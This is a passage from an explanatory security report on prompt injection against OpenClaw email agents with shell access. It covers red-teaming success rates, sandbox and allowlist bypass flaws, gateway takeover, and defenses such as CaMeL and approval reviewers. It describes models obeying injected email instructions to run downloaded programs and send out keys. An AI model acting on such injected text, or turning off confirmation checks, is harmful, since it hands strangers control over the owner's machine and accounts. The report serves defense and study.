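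The evidence for the full attack is weaker than for the others. Secure Blink's account is second-hand and doesn't name the model, report how often it complied, or explain how the sender got past the pairing check, which by default keeps strangers' WhatsApp messages from reaching the model.

The evidence is better for the Git flaw, or at least for one very like it. NVD's *CVE-2026-62200* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a fault in OpenClaw's environment filtering that allowed misuse of the same Git connection method. It affected versions before 2026.6.6, and only where the feature was enabled and reachable. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.6.6 Authentication Bypass via Git ext transport* rates the fault as high severity, credits its discovery to Chinmohan Nayak, and classes it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Neither record mentions WhatsApp,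 but the description matches closely enough that the flaw is probably part of the same attack.

The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that the security firm Cyera also used flaws to extend an injection. A prompt injection or a malicious plugin first got code running inside one of OpenClaw's sandboxes. The attacker then used the flaws to steal data and gain lasting control of the machine outside the sandbox. OpenClaw version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws.

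Software flaws can also let an attacker run arbitrary commands without injecting any text, and a model that refused every injection would not prevent it. In the one-click attack that MITRE investigated, a malicious link let the attacker connect to the gateway and change the agent's configuration. The attacker could then turn off the requirement that the user confirm commands, and run commands outside the sandbox.

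An owner therefore needs both updates and restrictions, such as a sandbox or an approval check. Updates fix known bugs that could make these restrictions fail, but they don't help an owner who never turned the restrictions on.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In SQL injection, too, software treats an outsider's text as part of a command. The established fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the outsider's text to the database separately. The database parses the command first, then uses the text only as a value, so the text can't run as part of the command.

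David C argues against the comparison on the grounds that nothing similar works for a language model. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes him as saying that a model simply predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which text is data, as OpenClaw does with email. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

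Someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart, but an owner deciding today whether to connect an agent to an inbox can't count on it.

Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in two practical ways. A database responds to the same input in the same way each time, so a programmer can test a fix and confirm that it works. Opus 4.8 received the same email in every attempt but ran the malicious code in eight and refused in two, so one refusal doesn't show that an agent is safe. An SQL attacker also has to write a valid database command and often guess table names. The Android Authority writer asked for bank details in plain English, and the model found the right file and worked out the commands.

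The lesson of SQL injection does apply once the model has written a tool call, because ordinary software handles the rest. A mail function that accepts only a message number works on much the same principle as a parameterised query, since the attacker's text can't turn it into a different operation. The Git flaw was also a conventional input-checking mistake with a conventional fix.

### The confused deputy

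David C prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. For example, a print service on a shared computer might be able to read every file. If a user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file tells the service to print it, the service does so because it checks only its own permissions. The email agent fits this description well because it has the right to run programs on the owner's machine, and the stranger, who lacks that right, gets the agent to run them.

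The comparison explains why the call looked legitimate at every step. The gateway received a request from a permitted user, the `exec` tool received a valid command, and the operating system ran a process with the necessary rights. These checks confirmed that the agent was allowed to act, but they did not identify who wanted the action.

The remedy for the print service is to check the requesting user's rights instead of the service's own, which works because each request comes from an identifiable user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports David C's view that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't carry over to language models, and the email example suggests why. The owner's request and the stranger's instruction enter the same context, and the model produces one tool call in the owner's session. The software can't reliably tell which of the two people the call serves,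 so it can't determine whose rights to check.

It could treat every call as the stranger's once the agent has read the stranger's email. This would block the malicious download, but it would also block the owner's next request if the owner asked the agent to save an attached invoice in the accounts folder. Some designs impose this restriction, at least for the riskiest actions. This makes them safer, but the agent can then do less of what people install OpenClaw for.

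Once a programmer corrects the one mistake in the print service's code, the same trick can't work again, but a model that learns to refuse one email may follow another with different wording. This is why the NCSC calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". By that standard, an agent that summarises email is much easier to justify if it has no shell.

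## How often models obey injected instructions

On a default OpenClaw installation that reads email, an attack's success depends mainly on whether the model follows the injected text. Developers now measure how often this happens, and their figures for recent models range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the attacks rather than the models.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. To interpret a reported rate, a reader needs to know which tools the agent had, how many attempts the attacker got, whether the attacker could refine the attack, and whether extra safeguards were running.

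### The newest measurements

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model. The report appeared on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's next version on 9 November, so the figures are one release old.

The first test is a fixed benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security firm that holds public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 distinct attacks from these competitions, all of which worked on many different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios and are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

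Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical desktop, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The Claude models ran without defences aimed at injection, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors hadn't targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This is fairer to the models that competitors had practised on, but the rates therefore cover only attackers who had never practised on the model being tested.

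In Anthropic's coding and desktop tests, the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and could prepare on the same scenarios, while in the browsing test it had only ten attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

| What the agent was doing | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
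|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | A stronger version, trained for longer | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a graphical desktop | Automated, trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Fixed attacks, developed against the older Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

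The safeguards were probes that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The browsing test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode".

All the successful attacks in the two coding tests without probes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has filters for requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology, and when the hacking filter triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the first coding test and about 64% in the second. In the second test, attacks succeeded in roughly nine out of ten of those requests, close to veganmosfet's result of eight out of ten with the same model in OpenClaw. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in that test and didn't follow the injection in any of them.

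That is an impressive record, but the filter determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, and it may have sent the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. Owners also can't choose to rely only on the newer model's resistance. If someone pays for Fable 5.1 and gives it a shell, Opus 4.8 may be the model responding when the work starts to look like hacking.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test.

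GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). It therefore failed about once in 10,000 direct attempts and once in 35 indirect ones. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads mail from strangers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an earlier model that also resisted direct injections better than indirect ones.

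There is less evidence on Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such attacks. If the claim is right, attacks can still succeed against a model that withstood every other published test.

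### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains known attacks, usually found by trying them on older models. Developers can raise a new model's score by training it to resist attacks of that kind, but attackers can also use attacks outside the set.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Google therefore automates the search for strong ones. In one of its methods, an attacker's model writes an injection, and the system under attack returns a score for how close the injection came to working. The attacker's model then uses the score to write a better one. The injection has to extract private information from conversations the attacker has never seen, which is harder than provoking a bad answer.

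OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI responded by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other.

Two coding tests in Anthropic's card come close to a controlled experiment on how the attacker's training affects its success rate. Both used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and ideas from human attackers. Both ran the same 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, but the second used a version of Shade that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 with its reasoning switched on, the success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Against the smaller Sonnet 5, it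 rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

The models' ranking also changed. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less safe against the second. An owner who chose between them based on the first test would have picked the one that did worse against the second attacker.

Even a modest update to a fixed benchmark can change a model's score. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Gray Swan's attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. By September the figure was 4.8%. The later results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, but they also included the fallback model's answers for the first time, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

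Shade's success rates could also overstate how often ordinary attacks succeed. Anthropic calls the set-up "deliberately permissive" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each failed attempt increases the risk of detection.

This objection is fair for a company's private system but much weaker for OpenClaw. Anyone can install a copy with the default settings, connect it to the same model and refine an email in private, as veganmosfet did, so the owner sees only the finished version. An attacker could also do more training than Gray Swan, which trained the first Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it on Fable 5.1 without further training.

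Older results show that models have improved even against attackers who adapt. SecurityWeek describes Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which generates many injections, tests them on the target, discards the failures and develops the rest. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 33.6% of the time. The ten-attempt figure for Fable 5.1 is 0.7%. The two tests used different attacks, so these figures don't establish a fiftyfold improvement, but known attacks clearly work much less often than they did.

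### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

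The measurements contradict the formula's assumption that the model has the same chance of failing each time, whatever happened before. In the first coding test, Sonnet 5 with reasoning followed 0.3% of the injections. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%), but the actual number was seven. In the desktop test, Opus 5 with reasoning followed the injection in five of 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario.

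Repeated attempts against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, also succeeded less often than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt on a graphical desktop worked 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the measured chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The likely explanation is that successes cluster. Attacks succeed repeatedly against some combinations of task, tools and wording, and never against others. In an extreme case, one agent set-up in 200 would always obey the attacker and the other 199 never would. The average success rate would still be 0.5%. An attacker who picked one agent at random and sent it 200 emails would have only a 0.5% chance of success, because every email would get the same result. An attacker who sent one email to each of 200 agents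 picked at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that obeys.

Real agents fall between this case and full independence. Clustering makes the formula's answer an upper limit for repeated attempts on one agent, provided the average rate stays the same. The formula can be about right for one attempt on each of many different agents.

An attacker who studies each failure and improves the email has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a calculation based on first attempts will underestimate the chance of compromise. Agents that share a model and a default configuration are also likely to share weaknesses, so an attack may fail against all of them or succeed against almost all. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

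For an owner, the share of scenarios in which the attacker ever succeeded is often more informative than the share of attempts that succeeded. With the probes on, the stronger Shade succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

All these rates apply only after an attack has reached the model, so they don't measure how often attacks reach real agents. Counts of "attacks" vary widely in what they include. A scanner may count instructions hidden in web pages or emails that no agent ever read. Even if an agent did read one, the model may have ignored it or followed it without causing any loss.

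OWASP's incident counts showed less publicly confirmed harm than the attention to prompt injection would suggest, although such counts may miss some cases. In one case, an attack that stole Cline's publishing secrets went beyond a demonstration and reached other people's computers.

Cross also cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot which showed that an indirect injection could extract data without the user doing anything, and IBM's estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This evidence shows that an attack is possible and that some incidents are expensive, but not how many incidents there are. Even a low count would be of limited reassurance, because attackers have more reason to try as more people connect agents to their inboxes and bank accounts.

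### Whether the remaining rate is low enough

In August 2025 Willison quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Someone who favors training models to resist injection could now reply that "secure" is the wrong standard. Companies let employees read email even though some fall for phishing, and they manage the risk. On this view, it is odd to demand perfection only from the model if it is fooled less often than a person.

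In one of the best results, reported by The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. In another, Fable 5.1 with auto mode on withstood all ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Anthropic says that even without the safeguards, the only attacks that succeeded in that test were in low-severity scenarios. An attack on a product with auto mode has to get the model to follow the injected instructions, avoid the probes that inspect incoming text and get past the classifier that inspects outgoing actions.

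The true success rate could be above zero even though no attempt succeeded. Successes cluster by scenario, so the 110 scenarios are a better measure of sample size than the 1,100 attempts. If 2.7% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would still include no vulnerable ones about one time in 20. The attacks were also developed against an older model, and the jump in Opus 5's coding results shows how much difference a better attacker can make.

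Relying on a model's training to resist prompt injection is riskiest when the agent has a shell. A phished employee may give away a password, but an agent that obeys one malicious instruction can run any command its process has permission to run, within seconds and perhaps with nobody watching. Even a low success rate is enough for an attacker, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If 10,000 agents each receive one malicious email and 0.1% of the attacks succeed, about ten machines are compromised.

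The reassuring browser results also don't carry over well to shell agents. Of the activities tested, coding is the closest to what a shell agent does, and the strongest attacker did best there. Connecting OpenClaw to a Claude model doesn't add Claude Code's auto mode, and some owners run small, cheap models like the ones that leaked Android Authority's fake bank statement.

An agent's yearly risk of compromise depends heavily on the attacker, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent with a shell receives seven malicious emails a year, each from a different sender, so that the attempts can reasonably be treated as independent. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on the fixed benchmark, 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise during the year is about 0.7%, which many owners would accept. At the stronger Shade's rate with the probes on, 12.80%, the chance is about 62%, which is too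 high for a machine that holds anything valuable.

Most attackers today probably succeed at a rate closer to the first figure than the second. But an owner can't count on facing a weak attacker, and one person who develops a more effective email can send it to everyone. A more resistant model is well worth having, since it stops most crude attacks without making the agent less convenient to use. For an agent with a shell and valuable accounts, it shouldn't be the only defense against commands in a stranger's email.

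## What restricts a tool: permissions, approvals, sandboxes and separation

An unrestricted tool accepts any argument and runs without a check that can refuse it, as the `exec` tool does on a default OpenClaw installation. An owner can restrict an agent's tools by removing some of them, limiting the arguments they accept, requiring approval, running commands in a sandbox or limiting which network addresses those commands can reach. These settings are largely independent, so an agent can ask permission for every command and still run each one with all of its owner's rights.

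The stranger's email that tells the agent to download and run a program is a good test of each restriction, because some restrictions stop the program but don't protect the mail.

### OpenClaw's default settings

| Restriction | OpenClaw's default |
|---|---|
| Tools available | Include the shell and messaging, even to other conversations and other messaging platforms |
| Arguments accepted by the shell tool | Any command |
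| Approval | None |
| Where commands run | On the owner's machine, outside any sandbox |
| Network | Whatever the owner's machine can reach |

OpenClaw's sandbox is almost certainly off until the owner enables it, although OpenClaw's own documents disagree. A diagram in the draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels the Docker sandbox, which runs commands in a container, as the default. But OpenClaw's security policy from early 2026 gives "off" as the default and adds that commands then run on the gateway's machine. *Sandboxing*, in a version from May 2026, agrees with the policy. It lists Docker as the default backend, meaning the software OpenClaw uses if the owner turns sandboxing on without choosing an alternative, which may explain the diagram's error. The threat model also contradicts its own diagram, because it rates malicious skills as a high risk partly on the grounds that they run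 with "no execution sandboxing".

OpenClaw's documentation is consistent about approvals. In May, it listed the mode without approval prompts, nicknamed "YOLO", as the default for commands on the owner's machine. The November version of *Exec approvals* has the same defaults.

OpenClaw describes its defaults as "conservative", which is fair about who can reach the agent but not about what the agent can do once it has read a stranger's text. The gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine, and most channels block strangers.

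### Which tools exist and what they accept

Removing a tool is the simplest restriction to rely on, because the software can't run a tool that isn't there. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* includes a read-only profile for an agent that a family shares. That agent can read files in its workspace but has no shell, browser or tools for writing files. If the gateway passed it the stranger's email, the program would never run. The agent could still give the owner a false summary or leave out a message the attacker wanted hidden.

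OpenClaw also publishes a shorter list of tools to remove from any agent that handles untrusted content. It covers the tools for reading the gateway's settings, scheduling jobs, starting other agents and sending them messages. The list doesn't include the shell, so an owner who applied it and changed nothing else would still be running the stranger's program, which could schedule its own jobs.

Two further settings confine the agent's messages to the conversation it is already in. With both on, an agent that summarises mail over Telegram can answer the owner but can't use its messaging tool to forward the mail to someone on Discord. The settings don't apply to the shell, so an agent that handles mail through a command-line program can still send it anywhere.

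An owner who needs some commands can put them on an allowlist and have OpenClaw refuse everything else. If the list contains only the mail program, OpenClaw refuses the stranger's download. But an entry that names only a program permits every use of it, so if the mail program can send and delete mail as well as fetch it, the attacker can make the agent do all three. The owner can add a pattern that limits the arguments, but any arguments are still allowed if the list also has an entry for that program without a pattern.

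OpenClaw can also add entries when the owner approves a command permanently. Since version 2026.8.1, each of these entries covers only that command with the same arguments in the same folder. Older entries weren't tied to a folder, so the upgrade deactivates them.

### Judging a command by its text

Before a command runs, allowlist software has to predict from its text what it will do. That depends on how the shell interprets the text, which program ultimately carries out the command and which options are in force. A wrong prediction about any of these can let a forbidden command through. Suwansathit and colleagues examined three flaws in OpenClaw's allowlist that its developers had patched separately over three days in February 2026. All three came from the assumption that software can identify a command by parsing its text.

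Even perfect parsing of a command may not reveal everything the command will do. For example, the usual command for running a project's tests does whatever the project's files define, so someone who edits those files can change what the command does without changing its text.

When a command needs approval, OpenClaw now checks more than the command's text. It ties the approval to the particular program on disk and, where possible, to the one script file that the program will run. If either changes before the command starts, OpenClaw refuses to run it. Its documentation describes the protection for script files as best-effort. A stricter setting requires approval for code written directly into a command, but it is off by default. Even with the newer checks, OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk of commands getting past the allowlist as high.

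Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a checker that models how the shell will interpret a command and rejects whatever it can't parse. This would help, but a shell is flexible by design, and the checker would have to account for every program the owner allows. An owner who needs only four operations would do better to give the agent four narrow functions instead of a shell.

### Approval by people and by models

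If OpenClaw is set to ask before running commands that aren't on the allowlist, it holds an unlisted command, such as a download requested by a stranger, until the owner decides. If nobody can answer or the request times out, it refuses the command by default. This matters for an agent that reads mail on a timer overnight, when the owner may be asleep.

An agent that can control the owner's screen might be able to click "approve" itself. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval windows out of the screenshots the agent receives and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other automation software on the machine, and OpenClaw advises owners against combining approvals with unrestricted computer use if they don't trust the model.

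Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition. Suppose an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in a year is malicious. The owner sees more than 14,000 harmless requests that year and gets used to answering "yes". Anthropic names approval fatigue as a reason for sandboxing commands in Claude Code, and OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* calls prompts "noisy for busy agents". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that some developers turn off permission checks because they are asked to approve every file change and shell command. These vendors are explaining new features, and they don't measure how often people approve something harmful. Still, the developers who turn off the checks are good evidence that frequent prompts can lead to an agent running without any permission checks.

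Both companies now offer a model as the first reviewer. In OpenClaw's optional "auto" mode, a command on the allowlist runs immediately. Any other command goes to a reviewing model, which can approve it once or pass it to a person. In the original design, the reviewer could approve only low-risk commands. According to the November documentation, it can also approve medium-risk commands and refuse commands.

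The reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the folder it will run in, the names of the environment variables and some technical analysis. The published list doesn't include the owner's request or the email. An attacker therefore has few ways to address the reviewer directly, but the reviewer can't compare the command with what the owner wanted. It would probably stop the download of an unknown program. It has much less evidence for judging a command that looks routine, such as one that sends a file to an address the owner might know.

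OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends auto mode for coding agents, but the project hasn't made it the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code now uses auto mode by default on most subscription plans, sending each tool call to a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

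A model reviewer doesn't become less careful with repetition, and it is clearly better than no review. But it is still a model judging text that an attacker has influenced, so its refusals are probabilistic, like those of the agent it supervises.

### Where commands run and what they can reach

A sandbox limits what any command can touch, so its protection doesn't depend on predicting what the command will do. In OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, commands and file tools run in a container. By default, the container has a separate workspace instead of the owner's files, doesn't inherit the gateway's environment variables and has no network connection. The stranger's download fails because there is no connection. If the program arrived some other way, it could run, but the Documents folder and the file of keys would not be in the container.

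A sandbox only protects the conversations it covers. OpenClaw's "non-main" mode sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but runs commands from the owner's main chat directly on the machine. OpenClaw's minimal example for turning on sandboxing uses this mode. An owner who copies it and then types "summarise my unread email" in the main chat has no protection from the stranger's program, because sandboxing in this mode depends on the conversation, not on what the agent reads. The "all" mode closes this gap by sandboxing the main chat too.

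Without a network connection, a mail program inside the container can't fetch mail and an installer can't download packages, so many owners will have a reason to open the network. The stranger's program can then be downloaded and run. It is still confined to the container but can send out anything it finds there, including fetched mail and any password the owner supplied for the mail program.

A narrower option is to allow connections only to the mail provider. This blocks the attacker's download server, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing the attacker, because that message goes through the permitted provider. A network filter can check only the provider's address, so the function that sends the mail has to enforce any limit on recipients.

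OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't cover the gateway or any tool the owner has exempted. A sandboxed agent that still has its messaging tool can therefore be tricked into sending private text to the wrong person. NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), the agent can write only to a few designated places and can't change the limits after the sandbox starts. This protects the rest of the machine better, but the agent still needs access to the accounts it works with.

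Coding agents have the same weak default. Slides from UT Austin on agent permissions explain that Claude Code's sandbox, which uses the operating system to confine shell commands and any processes they start, is off until the user enables it. With the sandbox off, protection depends on permission rules and the classifier, which must recognise a harmful command before they can stop it.

How well a container confines a command depends on its settings. Suwansathit and colleagues found that early versions of OpenClaw passed the sandbox's configuration to Docker without checking it. A bad setting could give the container access to Docker's own controls, and through them to the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests there had been little checking before. OpenClaw now refuses to share sensitive system folders and the usual locations of credentials with the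 container.

### Claw Chain and the Trail of Bits audit

Owners who turn on these restrictions depend on the code that enforces them. *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (Cyera, 2026) describes four flaws in that code. Cyera, a security firm, named them "Claw Chain". The severity scores use the industry's standard scale of 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
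| Writing outside the sandbox | 9.6 | Change settings or plant a program on the owner's machine | Keep hold of the file that was checked |
| Secrets exposed by permitted commands | 8.8 | Read keys and tokens from environment variables | Stricter parsing of shell commands |
| False claim to be the owner | 7.8 | Change the gateway's settings and schedule jobs | Tokens issued by the server |
| Reading outside the sandbox | 7.7 | Read credentials and other files on the machine | Keep hold of the file that was checked |

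The two file flaws had the same cause. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the sandbox and then opened it in a separate step, so an attacker could change what the path led to between the two. In the ownership flaw, the gateway verified that a program had a valid token but did not verify the program's claim that it was acting for the owner.

Cyera reported the flaws on 22 April 2026, and OpenClaw published fixes the next day. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) followed on 15 May. OpenClaw had fixed a very similar flaw only weeks earlier, in version 2026.3.31, but that fix left the flaw in other places. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes the earlier flaw, which was also a gap between checking a file and reading it.

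"Chain" is a slightly misleading name. An attacker who was already running code in the sandbox could use three of the flaws in parallel, and the flaw that exposed secrets affected only installations with an allowlist. The two file flaws were in OpenShell, an alternative to the Docker backend, so they didn't affect owners who used Docker. They didn't affect owners with no sandbox either, but an attacker could reach those owners' files without exploiting any flaw.

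The security firm Trail of Bits later examined OpenClaw more broadly as part of a programme it runs with OpenAI. Its engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source software and work with the maintainers to fix them. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 fixes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own post, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term version 2026.7.33. Several problems recurred:

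- A request passed through several steps, and the limits on it didn't always go with it.
- OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule could apply under one name and not another.
- The software checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
- A long-running task could continue after the owner had withdrawn its permission.

These resemble the causes of Claw Chain, which suggests that OpenClaw's restrictions fail mostly where one part of the program relies on another part's check. None of the findings was critical, which is reassuring, at least for owners who turn the restrictions on.

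### Separating reading from acting

With all the restrictions so far, the same model still reads the stranger's email and chooses the next action. Another approach is to prevent whatever reads untrusted text from acting on it.

Meta's Rule of Two applies this to a whole session. An agent that summarises email reads untrustworthy input and sees private data, so under the rule it may not also change anything or communicate externally without supervision. On its own, it can only show the owner a summary, so it can't run the stranger's program or forward the mail. This is less convenient for the owner, because replying to a message, filing an invoice or accepting an invitation now needs approval. If the agent does these things often, approval fatigue returns.

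The rule is advice about configuration, so it protects an owner only as far as the software prevents the agent from having the property the owner meant to exclude. An agent denied the messaging tool can still communicate through a shell with a network connection.

An owner could instead use two agents, one that reads mail but has no powerful tools and another that acts on the first agent's summaries. OpenClaw supports different tools and sandboxes for each agent. But a summary can pass the attacker's instruction to the second agent. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an early flaw that made this worse, in which OpenClaw stored a message from another agent as though a user had typed it. The developers added a label showing the message's origin, which helps, but the receiving model can still ignore it. Agents on the same gateway can also message each other by default, so the owner has to restrict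 that as well.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that avoids passing untrusted text to the model that plans the work. If the owner asks the agent to find the meeting time in Anna's latest email and send it to Ben, that model plans the task without reading the email.

1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program: fetch Anna's latest email, extract the time, look up Ben's address, send the time to Ben.
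2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the time in a fixed format.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with a security policy. It can refuse the call or ask the owner.

If Anna's email contains an instruction to download software, the instruction has no effect, because the planning model never reads the email and its plan has no download step. For the unread mail, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result, and nothing written in a message can add a step.

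This is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on either model refusing anything. It still requires a correct interpreter and sensible policies, and it restricts the agent's actions without ensuring that its information is true. The second model can still return the wrong time, and a summary can still repeat a stranger's lie to the owner.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal errands, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. The loss is modest, but it affects some of the tasks people most want an agent to do. A planner that can't read a web page can't "follow the setup steps on this page", because the steps are in the untrusted text. Someone also has to write the policies. Adding a shell would make the protection harder to implement, because one command can save untrusted text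 to a file and another can use it, so the interpreter would have to track the text through the file system.

Neither OpenClaw nor Claude Code separates reading from acting in this way by default. OpenClaw's threat model lists separate contexts for untrusted content only as a recommendation. Both projects have recently focused on using a model to review commands, which is easier to add to an existing agent than separation and restricts the agent less.

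An owner with a narrow task can still get much of the benefit by combining a model without tools and ordinary code. The model could sort each email into "invoice", "meeting" or "other", and a fixed program could file the message according to that word. An attacker could get an email filed in the wrong folder, but couldn't use the email to run a command.

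## Credential theft and takeover of the agent's controls

A sandbox limits what a process can do on one machine, but a stolen key works on any machine. Attackers can get an agent's credentials, or use one to get the agent, in three ways:

- The agent gives a credential away, because injected text asks for it or because a careless tool prints it.
- Malware or an intruder reads a credential from the disk without involving the agent.
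- An attacker obtains the token or password for the gateway and uses it to control the agent.

In the attacks described so far, the attacker usually ran a command first and stole credentials afterwards. HiddenLayer's researchers, for example, got OpenClaw to run their script and then had it send them its file of keys. An attacker who starts with the gateway's token instead logs in as the owner, changes whatever settings are in the way and then runs commands. The gateway treats the attacker as the owner, so the model's resistance to injected text offers little protection.

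### What an agent holds

An agent that reads messages and runs commands needs credentials for almost everything it does.

| Credential | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model provider's key | Run models at the owner's expense |
| Messaging tokens | Read and send messages through the agent's accounts |
| Mail access | Read private mail, including password-reset links |
| Cloud keys | Copy or delete stored data, or rent computers at the owner's expense |
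| SSH keys, which log in to other computers | Enter any server that accepts them |
| Gateway token or password | Control the agent and everything it can reach |

Malicious skills on ClawHub targeted the plaintext file that held OpenClaw's API keys, which are passwords for programs. In early 2026, every skill could read that file, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. OpenClaw has since added ways to keep keys out of its configuration, but old copies can remain. In May, OpenClaw told owners to check for leftover plaintext in the main configuration file, the login profiles file, the environment variables file and the generated model lists.

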